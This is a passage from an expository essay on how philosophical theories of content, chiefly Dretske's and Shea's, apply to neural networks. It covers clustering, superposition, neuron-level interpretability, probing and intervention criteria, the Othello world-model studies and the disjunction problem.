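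Sejnowski and Rosenberg then arranged the hidden-layer patterns in a tree by pairing each pattern with its nearest neighbour, each pair with the nearest other pair, and so on. The main fork separated vowels from consonants. Smaller branches grouped similar sounds, such as "k" and the hard "c". The task was to produce individual sounds, so the network had developed the division into vowels and consonants as an intermediate step.

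Shea's conditions fit this case well. NETtalk pronounced many new words correctly, and whether a letter is a vowel or a consonant is relevant to its sound. The theory also allows for mistakes. If the hidden layer grouped the "y" of a new word such as "yeast" with the vowels, it would misrepresent that letter.

A hierarchical clustering tree does not show which clusters are vehicles, the parts of the network that carry content. A cut near the top of the tree gives two clusters, and a lower cut gives many. In Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network, which learned to predict the next word, the hidden patterns separated nouns from verbs at the top level. Lower levels separated animate from inanimate nouns, and then words for humans from words for animals. Shea accepts several levels of vehicle where differences within a cluster affect later processing, so a single pattern may represent a word as a noun,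 as animate and as human. The tree shows only how the patterns are arranged, so an intervention is needed to show that later layers use that arrangement.

Clusters are an awkward candidate for Dretske's C. A cluster has no outgoing weight of its own for training to strengthen. NETtalk's vowel cluster, for example, affected the output only through the weights of all 80 hidden units. Shea's procedure identifies clusters at the end of training, from examples that the network already gets right, and before training NETtalk had no vowel cluster to recruit. Clusters are better suited to Shea's own account, in which a state can acquire its correlations and its role together.

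### Can different networks share content?

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a "state-space semantics", in which a pattern's content depends on its position in state space. In his early version, each axis, and so each unit, stood for a property. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two spaces are comparable only if their axes mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning was what the theory had to explain. Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* why the objection mattered. Two people can have the same thought, although their brains almost certainly never have identical connections or patterns of activity. If content depended on the individual units, they could not share the thought.

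Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared networks using a measure that doesn't depend on the axes. They presented the same inputs to two networks, calculated the distance between every pair of hidden patterns in each, and correlated the two lists of distances. Rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

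The test used networks with three hidden units each, which sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the colours in one of four codes and yielded 196,251 distances between pairs of samples. Among the five networks trained on any one code, the correlations between hidden layers were all above 0.87. Across three of the codes, they were above 0.8.

Two of those three codes had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so the similarity of their hidden layers is not surprising. The binary code is better evidence, because its correlation with the other two began at about 0.6. The fourth code numbered the samples from 1 to 627. As an input, it was almost uncorrelated with the others, though it carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order. Its networks ended up only somewhat less similar to the rest. In their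 fuller study of 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared networks with one to ten hidden units and found similar arrangements in all those with three or more.

Churchland took up the result in 1998 and revised his view. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to other meaningful points and on its causal relations to the environment. Fodor and Lepore still objected. They argued that an extra unit adds an extra dimension of meaning, so networks of different sizes cannot share a content, just as "wet and drinkable" cannot mean the same as "wet, drinkable and H₂O". Shea replied that this still treats units as the dimensions of meaning. If clusters carry the content, networks with 5 and 10 hidden units can both have a cluster for red things.

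Shea's reply succeeds, but it also makes the distances less important. On his theory, a matching arrangement is good evidence that two networks trained on the same inputs and outputs share their contents, but they could share contents even if their arrangements differed. One network might place red near purple and another place red near yellow, and each could still have a cluster for red. In Townsend's experiments, networks that sorted colours developed consistent structures that matched human judgements of colour, but in networks that recognised faces, the relations between the faces could differ from one network to another.

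A matching arrangement can also mislead researchers. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how a related method of comparing representations can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. In the photographs where every truck appears with a red star, for example, one network could sort by the trucks and another by the stars, and the distances between photographs in one network might still closely match those in the other.

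Much of this dispute doesn't matter for recruitment. Learning recruits an internal state C within one rat or one network, and Dretske's theory doesn't require the C in another rat to resemble it. If two states were recruited because they indicate the light, both represent the light, whatever their neighbours in state space. Shared content matters when psychologists want one explanation to cover many individuals, and on an indicator theory those individuals' states can share content because they indicate the same condition F.

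### Directions and superposition

A unit in the next layer adds up weighted activations, so it responds to how far a pattern lies along one direction in state space and ignores differences at right angles to that direction. If its weights on two hidden units are 1 and 0, for example, the distant points (1, 5) and (1, −5) have exactly the same effect on it. Shea argued that only closeness guarantees similar treatment by the next layer. That is true if the weights are unknown, but the weights of a trained network can be inspected, and they may make distant points equivalent. One response, which Townsend attributes to Azhar, is to treat the whole region of state space that leads to a given output as the vehicle. Most researchers who study language models turned to directions instead.

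They did so largely because of polysemantic units, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image network, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating polysemanticity, which is an observation, with superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. The features might instead lie exactly at right angles to one another, along directions that do not line up with the units.

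Two units allow only two directions at right angles to each other, but they can carry three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. In the table below, the directions are (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for trees. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets negative sums to zero.

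| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Dog" readout | "Car" readout | "Tree" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it comes out perfectly. When two are present, such as dog and car, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

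Gradient descent can recruit a direction as easily as a unit. Suppose that an output should be 1 for cars and 0 otherwise, that the pictures show one thing at a time, equally often, and that both outgoing weights start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first averaged update is

Δv = 0.5 × E[e · h] = 0.5 × ⅓ × (−0.5, 0.87) ≈ (−0.08, 0.14)

which points exactly along the car direction. What the direction indicates explains why both weights changed as they did. Dretske's C can therefore be perfectly definite without being a single unit.

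In a real model, no one knows the directions in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds a layer's activations a from a long list of candidate directions d:

a ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Training this second network penalises reconstruction errors and encourages most h values to be zero. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the directions serve as a dictionary of features, and the h values show which features are active and how strongly. The crosscoders used to trace detectors through Pythia's training extend this method to several snapshots at once.

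Each h would be a natural candidate for C, but it belongs to the auxiliary network, and researchers choose how many there are. The dictionary may also leave out much of what matters. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated, by rough extrapolation, that replacing one layer's activations with a 2024 autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An account of what training recruited can't rely on a dictionary that omits some of the states the network uses.

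In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) added vectors to a model's activations and found that a single direction produced four unrelated behaviours, one of them negative sentiment, depending on the strength of the addition. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. If a direction's effect can change completely with its strength, the direction alone is not enough to identify C.

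One might object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, since an optimiser searched for them. Hewitt sees no reason to regard the vectors from sparse autoencoders as more natural and invites critics to define the term. On a historical theory of content, the natural vectors are those that training recruited because of what they indicated, and nothing suggests that training recruited Hewitt's. Still, the experiment shows that pushing a model along a direction and seeing the output change is not enough to establish that the direction was a vehicle.

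Some vehicles may need more than one direction. Hewitt cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes vision models in which "rabbit" spans a few dimensions, with rabbit ears in one place and rabbit faces in another. Such a structure could work like a fuel gauge, whose dial has one function as a whole while each needle position represents a different level.

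### The return to single neurons

Several groups argued in 2026, mainly using evidence from language models, that single units are less mixed than they had seemed. If they are right, the search for hidden directions matters less. In language models, many of the hidden units, called neurons, sit in blocks between other kinds of computation. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use. Each neuron therefore already has its own output direction.

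Units also have a special status in the arithmetic because the function f acts on each one separately. Without f, the layer would be linear, and one could rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the output, so no set of axes would be better than another.

The evidence is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, single neurons gave a less complete and less understandable explanation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For language models, however, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features.

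Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Two projects in 2023 reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In one, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

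Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and better-designed models. The last layer of InceptionV1, an image network central to the early research, once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata improved the network's architecture, retrained it at the same size on the same data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, not ones that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds.

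The essay is informal, and its percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what one treats as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These choices matter for an indicator theory because they determine whether a weak response to a steam engine is an error.

If Cammarata is right, networks contain the kind of state C that Dretske's theory needs. It has its own outgoing weights, and researchers can follow it through training without an auxiliary network. But some neurons come to detect different things as they develop. One neuron first detected the sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If content were fixed at first recruitment, the later responses would be mistakes. It seems better to say that continued training gave the neuron a new function.

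Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neuron blocks they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single mode (a group of related functions) or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random passages with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

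These results suggest that C should be a neuron being strongly active, not just having an activation above zero. They do not imply that C involves only one neuron. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

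Researchers usually label a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. To put these additions into words, they used the J-lens, which averages over many text positions to estimate how a change in a layer's activations affects the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy contributions from some positions corrupt this average. Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

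That figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still respond to unrelated things at different times. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

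The neuron's output has a single function, promoting the word "John", but the neuron seems to indicate "password cracker or evangelist", unless one counts "the next word is John" as a feature of the input. Dretske's theory starts from what a state indicates, so the output does not settle the neuron's content. It does suggest how training could produce this mixture. Because "John" is the correct next word for both subjects, the same error signal would strengthen the neuron's response to each.

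Facts are harder to assign to a particular internal state (Dretske's C). Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Dretske's account could apply to each neuron separately, and training could have recruited each one for what it indicates without recruiting any single state for the fact.

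## How can one test whether a network represents a feature?

After choosing a candidate for C, such as a neuron, a direction or a whole layer, a researcher must test whether it represents a given feature. The network's behaviour cannot show this. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken before. She may have used a map, tried every road, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. Failing to arrive would not show that she lacked a map either, since a driver with a perfect map can meet a closed road.

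Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria that researchers can check from the inside. A set of activations represents a property if:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

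Harding took these conditions from existing philosophy and regards them as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition. Harding's contribution is a method for testing each condition experimentally. Some interpretability researchers have taken up the conditions, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### From criteria to experiments

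Harding cuts the network in two at the layer under study:

input s → encoder → activation h(s) → decoder → output S(s)

The encoder is everything up to that layer, and the decoder is everything after it. The task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as the loss. The property Z has a set of labels, such as "noun" and "verb", and every input has a true label.

To test for information, one trains a probe on the activations for some inputs and tries it on others. On average, the probe's loss (the same negative logarithm as in training on labels) cannot fall below the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activation is known, so

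I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − (probe's loss)

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech. A probe that fails shows little, because a better one might succeed.

Testing whether the system uses the information is harder, since no one knows how the decoder reads it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the decoder, choosing successful ones that are plausible given the decoder's design (for instance, a linear decoder should have linear probes). An *ablate* intervention then changes the activation so that all of these probes predict Z with less certainty. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information.

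The intervention must also leave other properties alone, which Harding calls the control condition. Suppose a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave", and this preference disappears when a researcher erases information about singular and plural. If the erasure also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, that could explain the result, so the test would not show that the model uses the singular/plural information. Probes for the other properties should therefore give nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention.

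A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions towards a chosen label, again while holding other properties steady. Harding calls this a *correct* intervention when the chosen label is the true one. An activation misrepresents Z if correcting it improves the output.

Harding's example is hypothetical. The language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. With invented numbers, the suspicion leads to these predictions:

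| Intervention | Probe: noun | Probe: verb | Probe's uncertainty (bits) | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | Ungrammatical |
| Ablate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Undecided |
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | Grammatical |

If the model still rejects the sentence after the correction, the explanation is wrong, at least for that layer.

The table also shows a flaw in Harding's definition of use. The definition applies to one input at a time and requires ablation to make the output worse, but here ablation should improve the output by removing a mistake. Read literally, the definition implies that the model does not use part-of-speech information, even though that information explains the error. A simple fix is to test for use across many inputs, most of which the network handles correctly, and to reserve the *correct* intervention for the failures.

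### Why a successful probe is not enough

A network from earlier in the discussion makes the basic problem plain. It has two frozen hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the target is x₁. Training brings the outgoing weights to v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. A probe can read either input perfectly from the hidden layer, but interventions separate them:

| Intervention | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | 0 |
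| Set h₂ to 0 | x₁ | 0 |
| Set h₁ to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverse the sign of h₁ | −x₁ | 2 |

The information about x₂ is present but unused. Ravichander and colleagues, and Elazar and colleagues, made this point about language models in 2021. Elazar's group used amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, removed the part of the activations it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes failed. They then tested whether the model's predictions got worse. Because any damage might hurt a model, they compared the result with removing an equal number of random directions. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe may still recover the property after this kind of erasure, and that the erasure may also remove information about other properties.

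A flexible probe can also learn to predict a feature that the network doesn't itself represent. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) test for this by giving each word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "sing" as a noun. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. If a probe of a given design can do this, its success with real labels is weak evidence that the network represents the feature.

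Sometimes the input gives the answer away before the network has done anything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve without the network, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Taking the floor into account can change how a probe's score looks. Probes of a gene-activity model scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the probes recovered similar shares, 57% and 52%.

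Garg also rechecked a well-known claim from 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier that saw only the wording was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success on these statements is little evidence for the claim. Transfer to a new subject is much better evidence. A wording-only classifier trained on the number statements performed at chance on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

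Even a probe that beats the baseline may be tracking something that merely accompanies the property. Yetman recounts a 2024 study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements, where accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar failure in probes for language proficiency, which tended to pick up the language and topic of a text. Yetman correctly replies that such a probe still shows that the activations are correlated with the property, but this meets only the first of Harding's criteria.

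### Similarity between models

Researchers also look for evidence by comparing models. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reported that models' representations become more similar with scale, even when one model processes pictures and the other processes captions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that chance similarity also grows with scale, for two reasons:

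- **Width.** With a fixed number of inputs, scores of overall geometric similarity rise as layers get wider, even for completely unrelated activations. For a standard score called centred kernel alignment, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs.
- **Depth.** Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher.

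Their remedy is to shuffle which picture goes with which caption and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and 1 is a perfect match, then

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

An observed similarity of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 shrinks to 0.14.

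Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. It reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. They also measured how many of the ten inputs nearest to a given input were the same in both models. The correlation between this overlap and ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The overlap expected by chance is only about 1% (10/1,023), however wide the models are. The models were similar in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart the inputs were.

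Gröger and colleagues call their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with identical geometry would also share neighbours. Calling it a refinement understates how much weaker it is. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the possible kinds of agreement between models and find that the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement at the top of the ranking, while the evidence for it comes from near the bottom.

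Neither hypothesis meets Harding's criteria, because a similarity score does not show whether either model uses the arrangement. Chance also affects probing, so a researcher who searches hundreds of neurons and reports the best one should shuffle the labels and repeat the search.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The fullest test of a representational claim uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs, but one has to work through the flips to know the discs' colours.

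Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network of the same type as GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. The network saw only the names of squares, such as "E3", and was never given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization does not explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

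Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. The best linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network, a gap so large that it is hard to attribute to the probe.

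To test whether the network used the represented board state, the researchers altered the activations until the probe predicted a different state for one square, without changing the list of moves. They repeated the change in several layers because later layers otherwise restored part of the original board. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted those it wrongly included or left out. Half of the 2,000 test boards were positions that no legal game could reach.

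Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black:

| Player to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Yours |
| White | Yours | Mine |

If m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and p is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then m × p is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Colour is therefore the product of m and p, which a weighted sum of the two cannot compute. If each player moves half the time, m alone is uncorrelated with colour. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels, compared with 75.0% with black and white.

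Nanda and colleagues could now change the board by simple addition. To turn a square from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The results of both studies are strikingly consistent:

| Change to one square | Average errors with no intervention | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Li: reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
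| Nanda: switch owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares discovering a network's representation of a game board to hearing someone call out legal moves and then finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board. In this analogy, probing is like finding the grid, and intervening is like moving a seed to see whether the calls change.

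Later work adds complications. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, their network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common as the board filled up, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares are then legal moves. Changing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network may well have more than one way to find a legal move.

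Garg retested the original network in October 2026, using as a demanding floor a classifier that receives who placed each disc and when but doesn't compute flips. This classifier labeled 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear probe scored 89%, recovering 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and a linear probe scored 99%, recovering 92% of the gap. Garg trained the probes on less data than the earlier studies did. The results still support the claim that the network tracks the board, but the evidence is much stronger for the "mine" and "yours" encoding that Nanda and colleagues found.

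By Harding's criteria, information and use are both well supported. The low error counts also give some assurance about the control condition, because an intervention that disturbed neighbouring squares would usually have produced the wrong set of moves. Misrepresentation has been tested less directly. The experimenters changed the activations so that they no longer matched the game, and the predictions followed the false board. In Harding's test, a researcher would instead start with a case where the network predicts an illegal move without intervention, correct the square that the probe gets wrong, and see whether the prediction becomes legal. The network in these studies makes too few mistakes to be convenient for this test. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be better, because it predicts illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

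### Interventions on larger models

No set of rules determines a language model's correct output after a change, so the predictions are looser. Yetman describes a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's large models. They used a sparse autoencoder to find directions for recognizable topics and held some of them at artificial values. When they set the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have and identified itself as the bridge. The model normally named physics as the most interesting science, but it named neuroscience when the researchers increased the value of a direction for brain science.

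Yetman thinks these directions appear to meet the conditions for representation, and the outputs did change as the labels predict. However, raising a direction far above its usual range mainly shows what it promotes, and a state can promote talk of bridges without reliably indicating bridges. The 2026 study of Qwen neurons by Tigges and colleagues is closer to what an indicator theory needs, because a description of what activates a neuron predicted values that the rest of the model could use.

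When removing a state leaves the output unchanged, the result is harder to interpret, because networks often contain redundancy and the state may still have been helping to cause the output. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and a lightning strike at the same moment, where preventing either one would not have saved the house. Removing the suspected causes separately and then together can reveal such redundancy.

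### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman offers a rival list of conditions. A state R of a system represents a feature if:

1. R carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information. (Someone who could use a map only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit what it shows about the streets.)
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
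4. R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient and remains neutral on whether they are necessary. Yetman's account differs from Harding's in two main ways. It does not tie representation to a single task, because a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city. It also leaves out misrepresentation.

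Yetman sees no need to include error among the criteria, because neither accuracy nor error explains success or failure without an account of how the representation is used. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is wrong about everything except the highways, will do well by staying on them.

Harding could reply that the *correct* intervention already takes the method of use into account, because it changes the activation and leaves the decoder unchanged. If correcting the map changes nothing for the highway driver, the map's errors about side streets do not matter to that task, as a task-relative account should imply. Yetman anticipates this appeal to tasks and argues that it makes representation too narrow to explain behaviour in general.

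A better reply, which does not depend on tasks, is that Harding requires only that error be possible in principle. In Yetman's own example, a map that gets most of Toronto wrong still counts as a map. The upside-down map shows that error does not always explain failure, but it does not show that something could be a representation without being capable of error. Yetman's objection does count against Harding's test, however, because a negative result does not prove that the state was accurate. Correcting an inaccurate state might fail to improve the output if the decoder handles the corrected state badly.

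### The missing history

All these tests examine a network as it is now, so they would give the same results for the accidental network and the trained one it duplicates. Probes and interventions therefore cannot by themselves show that a network has content that depends on its training history.

Harding's framework judges a network's outputs by how well they serve a task. The network's history could help determine what that task is, but the experimenter chooses it. Harding suggests that learning would make a network's task count as a function in Shea's theory, but notes that people use language models for tasks that no one trained them to do. The Othello network is an easy case because the researchers tested it on nearly the same task that they trained it for.

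One could repeat the probes and interventions on snapshots saved during training, as the studies of Pythia did for grammar, to see whether the network learned to track the discs before it learned to use that information, or learned both together. This would show the order in which the abilities developed, but not why they developed.

To test why a state gained control over the output, one could examine the weight updates. Let c be the activation along the "mine" direction for one square, and v the weight through which it affects the score of a particular move. In the simplest case of the recruitment equation, v grows in proportion to the average product of c and the error in that score. This average can be split into contributions from positions where the move's legality depends on who owns the disc on that square and positions where it doesn't. If the state gained control because it indicates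 the disc's owner, most of the growth in v should come from the positions where legality depends on the owner.

A more decisive experiment would change the training task. One could train a second network on the same lists of moves but have it predict every empty square, legal or not. The lists would still determine who owns each disc, but that information would no longer help reduce the error. If the original network tracks ownership because it is useful for prediction, the second network should learn which squares are empty and have little or no state that tracks who owns the discs. If it tracked ownership just as well, there would have to be another explanation for why the original network does so.

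## When two features go together in training, which one is represented?

Probes and interventions can separate two features only if the features sometimes occur apart, and in training they may never do so. If every cow in a training set stands on grass, feedback that strengthens a response to cows will strengthen a response to grass just as much. Philosophers discussed this problem in the 1980s as a puzzle about false belief.

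### Cows, and horses on dark nights

The simplest causal theory, which Jerry Fodor called the crude one, holds that a type of mental symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. *Covariance II* objects that things other than cats can cause a "cat" symbol. Suppose that cows reliably cause a certain state in someone's head, and that horses on dark nights do too. We want to say that this person sometimes mistakes a horse for a cow. But if the state expresses whatever reliably causes it, it means "cow or horse in the dark", and it is right about the horse. The disjunction problem is that any apparent mistake can be explained away like this, by adding its cause to what the state means.

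Fodor (1984) argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that causal theories inherently rule out false representations. If whatever causes a state is also the condition that makes it true, the state can occur only when it is true.

Dretske's early answer, from 1981, separated a learning period from everything after it. While someone is learning what cows are, a teacher makes sure the signals are good enough, for example by showing cows up close in bright light. The learner develops a state that responds selectively to the information that something is a cow, and this fixes what the state means. Later, a poorer signal, such as a horse seen at dusk, can set off the same state, which then falsely represents the horse as a cow.

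The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that Fodor made to this answer. One is that learning has no clear end, so there is no clear point at which mistakes begin to count as mistakes. The other is that a horse in the dark would also have set off the state if one had appeared just before learning ended, so we might as well say that the learner acquired a state meaning "cow or horse in the dark". One could reply that the teacher meant to teach "cow", but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and intentions are among the things the theory is supposed to explain.

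In a 1988 passage that Buckner quotes, Dretske grants that without a determinate function, one can always avoid attributing error to a system by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

### Is a training set a learning period?

Fodor's first objection is weak when applied to an ordinary network. Training stops at a recorded step, developers usually freeze the weights, and the training set contains everything the network learned from.

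One can test the second objection by saving a copy of a dog detector just before its last training update and showing the copy a fox, which it has never seen. If the activation is high, Fodor was right that a fox would have activated the detector during training. However, if the fox is added to training with the label "fox", and not just as a picture, the error signal starts to weaken that response, which suggests that the detector represented dogs all along. But someone has to choose that label. A person who wanted to sort dog-like animals from vehicles could have used the same training set up to that point and then labelled the fox like the dogs, so we cannot tell from the training set which labelling was intended.

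In the network with one hidden unit, the two inputs were originally independent and the target was x₁. If x₂ instead always equals x₁ in training, both inputs equal the target. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0.2 and v = 0.5, the output is 0.2 times the target and the error is 0.8 times the target. Both inputs covary equally with this error, so both weights rise by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, to 0.4. The hidden activation h now correlates perfectly with each input. If the inputs later disagree, their contributions cancel and h is 0.

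Other starting weights with the same sum give the same outputs throughout training, but different outputs afterwards:

| Starting w₁, w₂ | After one step | At the end of training | Final output if x₁ = x₂ = +1 | Final output if x₁ = +1, x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57, 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.67, 0.47 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47, 0.67 | 1 | −0.17 |

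The feedback was identical in all three rows. The starting weights alone decide which input wins when the two disagree.

A few exceptions in the training set change this. Let p be the share of training examples in which the inputs disagree, with x₁ still giving the right answer. The sum and the difference of the weights then change by

Δ(w₁ + w₂) = 2ηv(1 − p) · [1 − v(w₁ + w₂)]
Δ(w₁ − w₂) = 2ηvp · [1 − v(w₁ − w₂)]

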